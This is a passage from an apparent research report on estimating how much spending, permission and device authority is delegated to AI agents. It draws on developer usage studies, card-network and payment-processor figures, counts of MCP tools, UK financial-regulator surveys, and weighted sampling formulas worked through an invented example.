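The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. This mistake is easy to make when the text includes a person's message that the agent is only moderating. The count may also miss some involvement, because customers may review an agent's work later in ways that never appear in the request. The remaining 27% doesn't measure unattended authority, because a person can take part without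 approving anything.

### What privacy protections remove

Anthropic's researchers couldn't settle these doubts by reading the sampled calls, because they had no access to the text. They used a privacy-preserving analysis, which works roughly as follows:

1. Software draws a random sample of calls or sessions, together with the surrounding text.
2. A model reads each one and answers a fixed set of questions about it. It can also answer that the text doesn't settle the matter.
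3. The system groups similar items into clusters, such as sending meeting reminders, and calculates average scores for each cluster.
4. It discards any cluster with too few calls or too few customers.
5. Researchers see the remaining descriptions and averages, but not the messages.

Discarding small clusters protects customers, because describing a task that only one hospital performs could identify the hospital. But it may also remove the cases that matter most for measuring authority. If only four banks had agents that could settle payments with other banks, their cluster might disappear from the results, while a cluster for the meeting reminders that thousands of firms send would remain. Anthropic acknowledges that tasks performed by only a few customers won't appear. An overall percentage could still include the banks' calls, but readers wouldn't know what they were.

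Very rare uses may never form a cluster because the sample can miss them. A use that accounts for one call in ten million has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million calls. A developer could reduce both problems by counting its customers' largest grants of authority in full instead of sampling them, and by publishing one combined total for all the small clusters without describing any of them.

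### Later studies by developers

Anthropic and OpenAI published further studies in June 2026, but these mostly measure work rather than authority. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. A classifier listed the decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each user message set off about ten actions. The study also estimates what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, but this doesn't measure how much money the work controls, since a script that a freelancer would write for $50 might run a $5 million payroll.

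Anthropic was able to check some of these classifications against automatic records. The records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code. A similarly simple check on whether an action is reversible would be harder to find.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex use among individual users, organisations and OpenAI's own staff. Several of their measures rest on samples of between 0.1% and 4% of outside users. In the week before June 11, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool, though some of those turns were part of simple conversations. The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May. Each week, more than 10% of users ran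 three or more agents at once, and those agents may well have shared the same permission grants.

Neither study reports spending limits, permissions or irreversible actions. Both also give the least coverage to agents that run from a script with nobody present, which matter most for unattended authority. Anthropic excluded these non-interactive sessions from its study, although it calls them a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues excluded them from their measure of how long agents run.

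A report in Anthropic's Economic Index series (Anthropic, 2026) covered more products: the company's chatbot, its general-purpose agent Cowork, Claude Code, and API traffic sent directly to Anthropic. It still excluded traffic through clouds that process the data themselves. The report scores autonomy from 1 to 5. Among sessions that used Claude Sonnet, those in Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher than those in chat or Cowork. This suggests that people's choice of product affects how much they delegate, even with the same model. Anthropic also linked about 9,700 people's survey answers to samples of their sessions under its privacy protections. A developer could presumably link what people authorize with what their agents do in the same way.

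OpenAI has also measured its business customers' use in output tokens, the small units of text that a model produces. In June, Codex generated 64% of the tokens that enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined. Token counts are a poor guide to authority, since a request to transfer $1 million can use fewer tokens than a poem.

There is little evidence from other developers. Johnston and colleagues name two studies of agents from the search company Perplexity as the closest to their own. Google and Microsoft don't seem to have published anything comparable about what their agents do.

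### What a log should record

Even a larger sample of tool calls would not give a total of standing authority, because it would leave out grants held by idle agents. An estimate therefore needs a register of every grant, linked to a log of every action. With the fields below, someone could combine records like the woman's across millions of accounts.

| Record | Field | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
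| Register | Coded identifier for the principal | Counting a person once across accounts and products |
| Register | Dates of grant, change and withdrawal | Finding idle grants and totals for a given day |
| Register | Permitted effects and devices | Filling the permissions and actuator accounts |
| Register | Cap, currency and period | Filling the money account |
| Register | Identifier for the budget | Counting $100 once when several agents can spend it |
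| Register | Approval rule | Separating out unattended authority |
| Log | Grant and session identifiers | Joining calls into tasks and spotting combinations |
| Log | Model version, family and host | Grouping copies and knowing who can stop them |
| Log | Effect and amount | Measuring exercised authority |
| Log | Approver: a person, a model, a rule or nobody | Checking how often people really decide |
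| Log | Live or test | Excluding simulated trades |
| Log | Confirmed outcome | Excluding orders that failed |

With these fields, standing authority over money on a given day is the sum of the caps on all separate budgets in force that day, provided the caps cover the same period.

Almost none of this requires message content. A customer with a zero-retention agreement could keep both records itself and send the developer only totals, much as OpenAI's test system sends a safety signal without the underlying data. A single bank's total might still be commercially sensitive, so the developer would probably have to combine it with other customers' totals before publishing.

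Anthropic already lets API customers export records of their agents' activity in OpenTelemetry, a widely used format for software logs, and accepts profiles of those customers' own users. But firms that use the same format may still record different things under the same label. One firm might log an approval only when a person clicks a button, while another logs one whenever a rule allows the action. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research on such logs, lists "semantic portability" among the field's open problems, along with whether logs contain enough evidence.

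Deployers will often have the caps and approval rules, but they have little reason to share them unless a contract or law requires it. Confirmed outcomes are harder to get, because an agent's report that it paid a bill is weak evidence that the money moved. Confirming the payment requires outside data, such as bank or card network records.

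## Counting from outside: payments, tools and surveys

Visa and Mastercard can see whether a payment went through, no matter which developer's model ordered it. Surveys of firms and public lists of agent tools cover other kinds of authority. Nobody designed these sources to measure delegated authority, and most don't show which model was acting.

### What a card network can see

When the woman's agent spends $62 on groceries, the card network records the amount, the shop, the time and whether her bank approved the payment. This is good evidence of exercised authority. The record may not include the $100 cap, though, and a grant that the agent never uses does not appear in payment records.

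The network also has to be able to tell that an agent was paying. It can presumably recognise a purchase made through ChatGPT's wallet, because it issues the stand-in card number. But if an agent signs in to a shop that has the woman's card on file and buys something, the payment looks the same as if she had bought it herself. A count of recognisable agent payments is therefore a lower bound on the number agents make.

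Even a recognisable payment identifies only the product, not the model behind it. Visa has nearly 50 AI partners in production and expects that number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). A partner that runs a shopping service could switch to another developer's model from one month to the next. To divide payments by model family, someone would have to match Visa's records with each partner's log of which model placed each order.

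### The networks' latest figures

On an earnings call in late October 2026, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said that agentic commerce would remain "very small" next to the rest of Visa's business over the coming year. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but didn't disclose how many came from agents (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). At that volume, "very small" could mean about 2.8 million agent transactions a year (one in 100,000) or 281 million (one in 1,000).

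According to Hobart-Williams, in July Mastercard cited research that estimated agent-mediated purchases at 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. That would make the average agent-mediated purchase about half the size of the average online purchase.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what "agent-mediated" covers. The figures measure exercised authority if it means that an agent completed the purchase, but much of the total is advice if it includes purchases that a chatbot recommended and a person then paid for. The difference could be large. PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reported on September 8 that McInerney thought consumers were using AI to shop but not yet handing agents control of payments.

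The July estimate also predates Muse and ChatGPT's wallet. If agent purchases were still half the size of the average online purchase, as the July percentages imply, Muse's average of more than $200 would mean that people typically spend more than $400 at a time online. That seems unlikely, so either Muse's users are unusual or the July percentages no longer describe what agents buy. Forecasts don't help much, because some analysts expect a market of up to $5 trillion by 2030 and others expect a tiny fraction of that.

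Visa expects payments between businesses, particularly automatic invoice payments, to be among the first kinds of agent payment to catch on. One large company's invoice agent may control more money than thousands of grocery budgets. Card data would miss many of these payments because companies often pay invoices by bank transfer.

Payment volumes can also be small when grants are large. If the 20 million assistants with grocery budgets spent an average of $5 a month, the card networks would record only $100 million of the $2 billion granted. The networks' figures are a reason to doubt that agents already move a significant share of the world's money, but they are little help in estimating how much agents could move.

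### Payments without a card

Agents can also pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. Most stablecoin transfers appear on public ledgers called blockchains, where anyone can read the amount, the time and the two addresses involved. Outsiders can't see individual payments in card data.

A cryptocurrency address does not show whether a person, an ordinary trading program or an AI agent sent the money, or which model the agent was running on. Fast or regular transfers aren't a reliable sign of an agent either, because simple programs were trading cryptocurrency long before today's agents existed. Any total for agents therefore depends on somebody's list of addresses that agents control. The total can also be too high, because a transfer between two addresses with the same owner looks like a payment.

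Stein finds a trend towards tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency, and warns that such payments are harder to reverse and face less regulatory oversight. Counting these tools shows that developers are building ways for agents to pay, but doesn't measure how much money has passed through them.

### Counting tools

Payment records don't cover an agent's access to a mailbox or a database. Stein studied that access from the outside by counting the tools that developers publish for agents. The study covers tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024 for connecting agents to external services. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as one for reading a calendar and another for adding events.

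Stein searched GitHub, a website where developers share code, for projects that described themselves as MCP servers, and added others from the Smithery registry, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects that no GitHub user had starred, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check that the rest were real servers with clearly defined tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

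Claude then sorted the tools into those for perception, reasoning and action. It classed each server as narrow-purpose (connecting to a single company's service, for example) or general-purpose (controlling a web browser, for example). Stein could add monthly download counts for 3,854 of the servers from the two main sites that distribute such software.

Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning checked Claude's labels by classifying 100 tools each. They agreed with Claude 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.7. Agreement on whether a server was general-purpose was weaker, at 72% with a kappa of 0.3, so the findings on browsers and similar tools are less certain.

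Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months. Among tools published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools for controlling browsers and computers drove most of this growth. Total downloads also grew, from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

The number of servers with payment tools grew 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The number of tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period. Payment tools seem to have roughly kept pace with the rest, so the increase isn't evidence that developers were turning towards payments in particular. The exact count is also uncertain, because human raters agreed with Claude's payment labels 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42.

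Most action tools serve work with moderate stakes, such as administering computer systems. Tools for high-stakes occupations usually handle the less critical parts of the job. Medical tools, for instance, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. Stein treats these findings as a lower bound, because companies may keep their most powerful tools private.

### Why a download is not a use

A download records that somebody installed a server, but one person may install the same server many times or use it without installing it. A developer whose coding agent starts on a fresh virtual machine every morning may download the same server 200 times a year. A million people who switch on a connector inside a chatbot may add no downloads, because the chatbot's developer hosts the connector. Stein therefore warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

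The share for action tools also depends on Stein's assumption that each installation of a server counts as one use of every tool on it. Stein makes this assumption because the distribution sites count downloads by server. Suppose a calendar server has one tool for reading events and three for adding, moving and deleting them. Each download then adds one use of a perception tool and three uses of action tools, even if the person who installed it only reads the calendar.

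As a partial check, Stein compared the downloads with use counts from Smithery, which include servers that run remotely. Software and other IT tools made up 90% of downloads but 80% of Smithery uses, so the download figures lean towards developers. The comparison covers only one platform, though, and can't measure how far downloads misstate the share of actions.

Downloads also don't reveal which model an agent runs on, which matters even more for a count of delegated authority. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all support MCP, so agents running on any of their models can use the same payment server. The data name particular models only to show who wrote the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 28% of the servers, and Claude had helped with 69% of those. The 69% isn't Claude's share of agent activity, because a server that Claude helped write may be used mostly by agents running on GPT-6.2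 Astra.

A published tool is also not itself a grant of authority. A payment server gives an agent no authority until somebody installs it and connects an account, and researchers can't learn the account's balance or spending cap from the server's code or download count. The tool count is most useful for learning which kinds of authority people may soon delegate. For example, an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did.

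### The browser problem

The growth of general-purpose tools makes even this use of the method harder. A tool that sends cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, so Claude can label it and an analyst can count it. A browser tool might be used to read the news, buy a sofa or delete a company's customer records. A count of agents that can make payments would have to include every agent with a browser and access to a stored card, so counting only payment servers would give a figure that is far too low.

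General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the study period, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that can act. Stein expects tool counts to become steadily less informative about particular industries if the trend continues. They would be useless if agents started building their own tools as needed.

Stein also suggests tracking "skills", which are published instructions for a particular workflow that uses general tools. A skill for filing expense claims in a browser reveals a purpose that the browser tool does not. But agents can often do simple tasks without written instructions, so a count of skills would probably miss many ordinary purchases.

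For finance, Stein proposes tracking indicators on the receiving end: agents' share of all transactions, whether their activity bunches up in certain markets or at certain times, how closely their actions are correlated, and early signs of stress in payment systems. These indicators would still measure only exercised authority, but they would work whatever tool the agent used, provided that banks and shops could recognise agents, perhaps through identifiers the agents carry.

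### What British regulators asked

Regulators can ask firms about permissions that downloads and payments don't reveal. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the fourth survey in a series, conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded. Of these, 105 completed the full survey, which included the questions on agents. Among those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

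The survey distinguishes four levels of autonomy. Firms could report more than one, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The numbers of firms below are calculated from the percentages. The last column compares each level with this report's definition of unattended authority.

| What the agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number | Unattended authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% | 84 | Little or none |
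| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 | Probably, wherever the rules allow an action |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 | Yes, for the other actions |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 | Yes |

The share of firms that have given agents some unattended authority could be closer to half than to 2%, because firms that chose the second level may also let agents act without approval. Suppose a bank's agent may pay any invoice under £10,000 that matches an order. The bank would probably choose the second level because the agent works within predefined rules, but no person approves the individual payments.

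The survey also doesn't show how much authority those firms have delegated. The two firms out of 105 that have broadly autonomous agents might be small brokers or two of the country's largest banks. The 105 are not a random sample of financial firms, and even if they were, the true share with such agents could be anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 7%.

The answers about particular activities are more useful. At most 9% of the firms, or about nine, were using agents for sensitive work such as placing trades, making payments or approving decisions about customers, or planned to within a year. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that some of the largest American firms, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, don't let AI decide trades by itself either. Automated messages to customers are more common, with 16% of the British firms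 already using agents for them and 34% either doing so or planning to. A spending total would leave out the authority to send these messages, even though a false message from a bank to all its customers could do a lot of damage.

### Third parties, clouds and models

The same survey contains the best evidence here of how much financial firms rely on outside AI. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that third parties supplied 39% of all the AI systems in the survey and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material. The share for highly material systems was 35% in 2024.

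These highly material systems are presumably the ones whose failure would matter most, but they were only about 7% of the total, so the 53% amounts to roughly one in 27 of all reported systems. A third-party system might also be a fraud detector from a decades-old vendor, with no agent or language model, so the 53% can't be used to estimate how much firms have delegated to models such as Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra.

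Almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten firms with the most accounted for 43% of all systems. A survey that missed two or three of those ten could produce a badly wrong total, even if most other firms responded.

Three providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. This figure measures dependence on data centres. A data centre failure can disrupt several firms at once, which is one reason the Treasury has placed four cloud firms under extra oversight. The figure doesn't measure dependence on a model family, because two banks on different clouds may both use Claude, while of two banks on AWS, one may use a model from Anthropic and the other a model from OpenAI.

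The previous edition of the survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), came closer to the right question. It found that the three most common model providers made up 44% of all the providers that firms named. The figure counts mentions, so a bank that used a model to summarise meetings added as much as one that used it to approve loans. The survey also dates from November 2024, before most of the agents in this report existed.

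Firms may not be able to name the model even if a regulator asks. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they built themselves, and that 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. A bank may buy invoice software without knowing that it runs on an OpenAI model, or that the vendor switched to a Google model last month. The regulator would need to ask each supplier in the chain until one could identify the model.

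### How the wording changes the answer

Other surveys seem to contradict the British regulators. CIO Dive cites a June report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. That means about 58% of the firms had autonomous agents, compared with the regulators' 2%. Most of the gap could disappear if the Alliance's respondents counted any agent that acts within rules as autonomous. The question "Is your agent autonomous?" is too vague to support an estimate of unattended authority.

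Broader business surveys are vague in a similar way. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, but both an AI system that files support tickets and one that moves money between accounts could qualify. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. It measures adoption carefully, but it counts a firm where staff use a chatbot to improve their emails the same as one whose agents run its payroll.

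Surveys can at least show which provider a company uses. In an August VentureBeat survey, 162 enterprises named the main platform they use to run agents (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). OpenAI's was the most common at 33%, followed by Google's at 24% and Anthropic's at 11%.

The gap between developers depends heavily on the survey question. In the same survey, 75 enterprises used OpenAI's agent platform for some purpose and 45 used Anthropic's, a ratio of less than two to one. But 52 used OpenAI's as their main platform and 17 used Anthropic's, a ratio of about three to one. Like counts of customers, neither ratio measures how much each enterprise's agents are allowed to do. An agent built on one developer's platform may also call another developer's model.

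Another problem with consumer surveys is that people report what they would be willing to do, not just what they have done. In research by the FCA, 16% of British consumers used AI to support their personal finances, mostly to explain or compare things. About one in five of those users, or about 3% of all consumers, had uploaded personal financial documents. But 13% of all consumers said they would be willing to give AI real-time access to their banking data, and willingness fell as the AI's autonomy increased.

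An upload gives the AI a copy of some documents, while real-time access is a standing permission. Neither lets the AI move money. A survey to measure delegated authority would ask what each respondent's agent can do today, how much it can spend without approval, and which product it belongs to. Respondents could check a spending limit in their settings more reliably than judge how autonomous their agent is.

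### Locks, vehicles and robots

None of these sources gives a usable count of the homes, vehicles or robots that one model can operate. Stein has a category for physical tools, such as robotic arms and laboratory equipment, and the published tools include some for navigating drones. But a drone tool with 500 downloads may control 500 drones, one drone whose owner often reinstalls the software, or a simulated drone.

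Manufacturers are a better source, because a lock that an agent can open over the internet is usually registered with its maker. Sales figures alone would give far too high a number. Suppose a company has sold 10 million smart locks, of which 8 million are still online. Owners have linked 1 million of those to an AI assistant, and 200,000 let the assistant unlock the door without asking. The actuator account should record standing authority over 1 million locks and unattended authority to unlock 200,000. These numbers are invented, but a real manufacturer could probably supply its own, though not the name of the AI model behind the assistant.

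Vehicles are harder to count because one car may respond to several models. An assistant may be able to warm the cabin and unlock the doors while another developer's software does the driving. Counting the whole car under the assistant's model would then greatly exaggerate the assistant's authority. The same applies to a household robot that takes spoken instructions through one model and controls its arms with another.

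Devices in fleets are probably the easiest to count. A company that runs 3,000 delivery robots has a list of them, and somebody there can usually find out which software controls them and who can stop it.

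## Turning partial counts into a total

Nobody can count every grant of authority that one model family holds. Deployers keep many of the spending caps in their own databases, so someone has to ask for each cap and check what it covers. It takes less work to do this for a sample of grants and estimate the total from the sample.

### Weighting each sampled grant

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for such estimates, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952:

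T̂ = Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ), added up over every grant i in the sample

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i | A label for one sampled grant |
| yᵢ | The size of that grant, such as its cap in dollars a month |
| πᵢ | The chance, between 0 and 1, that the sampling method had of picking that grant (not the number 3.14) |
| Σ | Add up the results for all the sampled grants |
| T̂ | The estimate of the true total, T |

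Dividing each sampled grant's cap by πᵢ, its chance of selection, accounts for the grants that the sample missed. A grant with a $100 cap and a 1-in-2,000 chance of selection adds $200,000 to the estimate, for itself and 1,999 others. Over many repeated samples, that grant would appear on average once in every 2,000, so its average contribution would be $100, equal to its cap. The same is true of every other grant, so the estimate is right on average however unevenly the caps are spread.

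This works only if the analyst knows every πᵢ and none of them is zero. A bank that keeps its records in its own cloud storage and shares them with nobody has no chance of being selected, so no weighting can account for its grants in the total.

The rest of this section uses the invented example below, in which one model family has 20 million accounts, each with one grant. The analyst knows how many accounts are in each group but not each account's cap.

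| Group | Accounts | Mean monthly cap | Total per month | Share of accounts | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 18 million | $100 | $1.8 billion | 90% | 17% |
| Small businesses | 1.9 million | $2,000 | $3.8 billion | 9.5% | 36% |
| Larger accounts | 100,000 | $50,000 | $5.0 billion | 0.5% | 47% |
| All | 20 million | $530 | $10.6 billion | 100% | 100% |

### When half a percent of accounts hold half the money

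Suppose the analyst draws 10,000 accounts at random, each with a 1-in-2,000 chance of selection. The sample will contain about 50 of the larger accounts, with a standard deviation of about 7 (√(10,000 × 0.005 × 0.995)). Each one adds $100 million to the estimate on average, so drawing 57 instead of 50 raises it by $700 million. Seven extra consumers would raise it by only $1.4 million. About 9,000 of the 10,000 sampled accounts will belong to consumers, the group that matters least to the total.

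Sampling each group separately lets the analyst set the number of larger accounts in the sample in advance. The analyst could draw 1,200 consumers, 3,800 small businesses and 5,000 larger accounts, which gives them selection chances of 1 in 15,000, 1 in 500 and 1 in 20. The same formula works with these unequal chances. If the sampled larger accounts average $50,000, they contribute 5,000 × $50,000 × 20, or $5.0 billion, to the estimated total.

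The remaining error comes from differences between caps within each group. If the standard deviation of the caps in each group equals the group's mean, the estimate will typically miss the true total by about $1.0 billion with the plain random sample and $0.1 billion with the separate samples. A plain random sample would need about 900,000 accounts to be as accurate as the separate samples.

Real caps could easily be more uneven than that. Suppose 100 of the larger accounts have caps of $10 million each, or $1 billion in total, and the others average about $40,000. A plain sample of 10,000 has about a 95% chance of missing all 100, and the estimate will then typically be about $1 billion too low. If the sample includes one, that account alone adds $20 billion to the estimate. The estimate is still right on average over repeated samples, but that doesn't help someone who can draw only one.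 It is better to check all 100, so that each has a πᵢ of 1 and adds only its own cap to the estimate.

The sizes of agents' purchases suggest this unevenness is real. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, tracks the orders agents place with its merchants. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that 72% of these orders were for less than $200 and 4% were for more than $1,000. The average order over the 90 days to November 29 was $237, so the 4% must have accounted for at least a sixth of the money. These are mostly consumer purchases, and businesses' caps are probably even more uneven.

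To sample the groups separately, the analyst has to know which accounts are large before seeing their caps. A customer's bill for using the model is a poor guide, because the model can make a large payment using few tokens. If an account with a $1 million cap is mistakenly grouped with the consumers and then sampled, it will add $15 billion to the estimate, because each sampled consumer account stands for 15,000 accounts. An analyst who finds such an account should look for others like it and move them all to a separate group, rather than delete it as an outlier.

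Refusals can distort the total more than random sampling error. Suppose only 60% of the larger accounts in the sample answer, with an average cap of $50,000, and the analyst weights their answers to represent the rest. If the 40% who refused average $200,000, the group's true total is $11 billion, but the estimate is $5 billion. A larger sample with the same refusals would be wrong by the same amount. Banks and other large firms are probably the most likely to refuse.

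### Unattended and exercised money

The $10.6 billion is standing authority, the most the agents could spend in a month under the grants in force. To estimate unattended authority, the analyst replaces each yᵢ with the part of the cap the agent can spend without a person approving the purchase. If 60% of the $10.6 billion needs approval for each purchase, the other 40%, or $4.24 billion, is unattended.

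It matters that the 60% is a share of the money, not of the grants. If instead 60% of the grants needed approval, and all 12 million of those belonged to consumers, they would cover only $1.2 billion and leave $9.4 billion unattended. If the 12 million included every business and 10 million consumers, they would cover $9.8 billion and leave $0.8 billion unattended. So if a developer publishes only the percentage of users who have approval switched on, readers can infer very little about the unattended total.

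For exercised authority, yᵢ is what the agent spent during the month. If agents spend 5% of their caps, the total is $0.53 billion. That total includes purchases that people approved, so it is not a subset of the $4.24 billion.

### Mistakes in the grants themselves

All three totals depend on the entries in the sample being correct. Weights multiply mistakes along with everything else.

Suppose the woman with the grocery budget connects the same card, with the same $100 limit, to a second assistant that uses the same model family. The two assistants can still spend only $100 between them, but adding their grants gives $200. An analyst can detect this double counting when the same budget identifier appears under two accounts. Because the budget can be sampled through either account, the analyst can enter $50 each time it appears, which brings the expected total back to $100. If each agent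 has its own stand-in card number, the developer may not see the overlap, and only the card network or the bank can match the numbers. If up to 2 million of the consumer grants in the example duplicate others in this way, the true total could be up to $0.2 billion lower.

Chains of agents can cause much larger errors. Suppose a company gives its purchasing agent $50,000 a month. That agent passes the whole budget to a second agent that compares suppliers, which passes it to a third that pays them. A log that treats each handover as a new grant shows $150,000. If every larger account in the example worked like this, their $5.0 billion would become $15 billion and the overall total would be $20.6 billion. If the register lists who issued each grant, the second and third are easy to recognise because an agent issued them. The money account should include only the company's original grant. Exercised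 spending can also be overcounted if all three agents log the same payment. Comparing the log with the bank's record of charges reveals these repeats.

The caps on dormant grants belong in the standing total as long as the grants still work. Sampling only accounts active in the past month would leave them out. The omission could be large for a product like Muse, which many more people have set up than use each week. Counting caps on expired cards would make the total too high. Both kinds of grant appear in the sample with a cap and no recent spending, but checking whether the card is still valid separates them. If up to 2 million of the example's consumer cards have expired, the total could fall by another $0.2 billion.

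Some grants have no cap, so there is no yᵢ to enter. Treating the missing cap as zero would leave out what may be the largest grants. Some databases record "unlimited" as a very large number, and entering that number can be worse. A larger account with a recorded cap of $999,999,999 would add $20 billion to the total by itself. The practical limit is usually the account balance or the card's credit limit. If that limit is unknown, the analyst can report the number of uncapped grants beside the total. Suppose the example has 500 more business accounts with no cap and credit limits that could be as high as $2 million each. The low estimate leaves these accounts out, and the high estimate adds $1 billion for them.

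Finally, some products don't reveal which model they use. Forter's table shows each product's share of agents' spending over 90 days: 46% for Muse, 28% for OpenAI's two shopping products, 18% for xAI's Grok, 7% for an agent called Instinct and 1% for Google. The table doesn't list a developer for Instinct, so its 7% could belong to any family or to several. Such cases call for two totals, one that leaves the product out and one that includes all of it. If deployers that won't name their model hold a further $1.2 billion in caps, that amount goes into every family's high estimate, including that of the family in the example.

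### Checking the result against shop sales

An estimate with this many possible errors needs an independent check. Retail sales provide one, but only for what agents spend. The calculation multiplies the value of all online shopping in a period by the share that agents handle and by one model family's share of the agents' spending.

For the first number, the State of AI Report cites Salesforce's figure of $1.29 trillion for global online sales in the 2025 holiday season. That is about $645 billion a month if the season covers November and December. Sales this year are probably only a little higher. Salesforce put global spending in Cyber Week 2025 at $336.6 billion, and *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (Hale, 2026) reports that Salesforce forecasts $357 billion for this year's event, which is 6% more if the two figures cover the same days.

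The agents' share is much less certain. 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026) gives it as 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. Mastercard cited the same percentages in July, so they probably weren't measured this season. They also imply that the average agent order is worth about half the overall average, whereas Forter found that agent orders this season averaged $218, more than twice the $98 average for direct purchases. Agent orders on Forter's network grew 16-fold between the start of September and the end of November, so a share from July would also be badly out of date.

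Over the Black Friday weekend, Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). That was about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments it processed over the same weekend in 2025. Adyen, another payment processor, put the agents' share for the weekend at less than 0.5% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). A count of orders points towards the lower figure. Agents placed about one order in 6,150 (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). If those orders were 2.2 times the usual size, as on Forter's network, agents handled about 0.04% of the value.

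Forter's 46% for Muse is the best available figure for one family's share of spending. *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic* (Prior, 2026) reports a higher share from the security company HUMAN, but that figure measures activity on retail sites, and an agent can visit many pages without buying anything. The table below uses both figures, along with the 28% for OpenAI's products, and gives all results in dollars per month.

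| Agents' share of online sales | All agents | Family with 28% | Family with 46% | Family with 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (from Stripe's figures) | $0.32 billion | $0.09 billion | $0.15 billion | $0.23 billion |
| 0.2% (凤凰网) | $1.3 billion | $0.36 billion | $0.59 billion | $0.90 billion |
| 0.5% (Adyen's upper limit) | $3.2 billion | $0.90 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.3 billion |

The table therefore gives a range of $0.15 billion to $1.5 billion a month for a family with 46% of agents' spending. In the invented example, consumers' caps total $1.8 billion, so if their agents spend 5% of that, they spend $0.09 billion a month. This is below the range, so the check gives no reason to think the estimate is too high. An estimate of $5 billion a month would fail the check, and the analyst should then look for payments that were logged several times.

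The figures for Muse are probably too high, because the table applies Muse's share to worldwide sales, but Meta launched it only in the United States and Canada. SAP's *The state of e-commerce* (2026) reports American online sales of $326.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $109 billion a month. Using that base would cut every Muse figure by about five-sixths, partly because the first quarter has no Christmas shopping.

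凤凰网 reports that about a quarter of Muse's 10 million users shop with it. If each of those 2.5 million people had made one purchase of the average size, about $200, in the first six weeks, they would have spent $500 million, or about $12 million a day. Stripe, which processes payments for Muse, recorded only about $5 million a day from all agents on the busiest weekend of the year. Many of the 2.5 million may have used Muse only to look for products, or Muse may often pay with a card that the shop already has on file, which Stripe might not recognise as an agent's purchase. Either explanation would change the estimate of exercised authority, and Meta could presumably check both against its own records.

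Shops would find it harder to settle. In October, PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage* found that 90% of merchants saw signs of AI shopping, but none of those selling through their own sites or apps could consistently follow a visit from an AI tool through to a purchase. Forter reports that 80% of agent orders in the week of November 23 went through a shop's ordinary web pages, where an agent fills in the same forms as a person, up from 15% in early September. If companies fail to recognise many of these orders, even Adyen's 0.5% may not be an upper limit.

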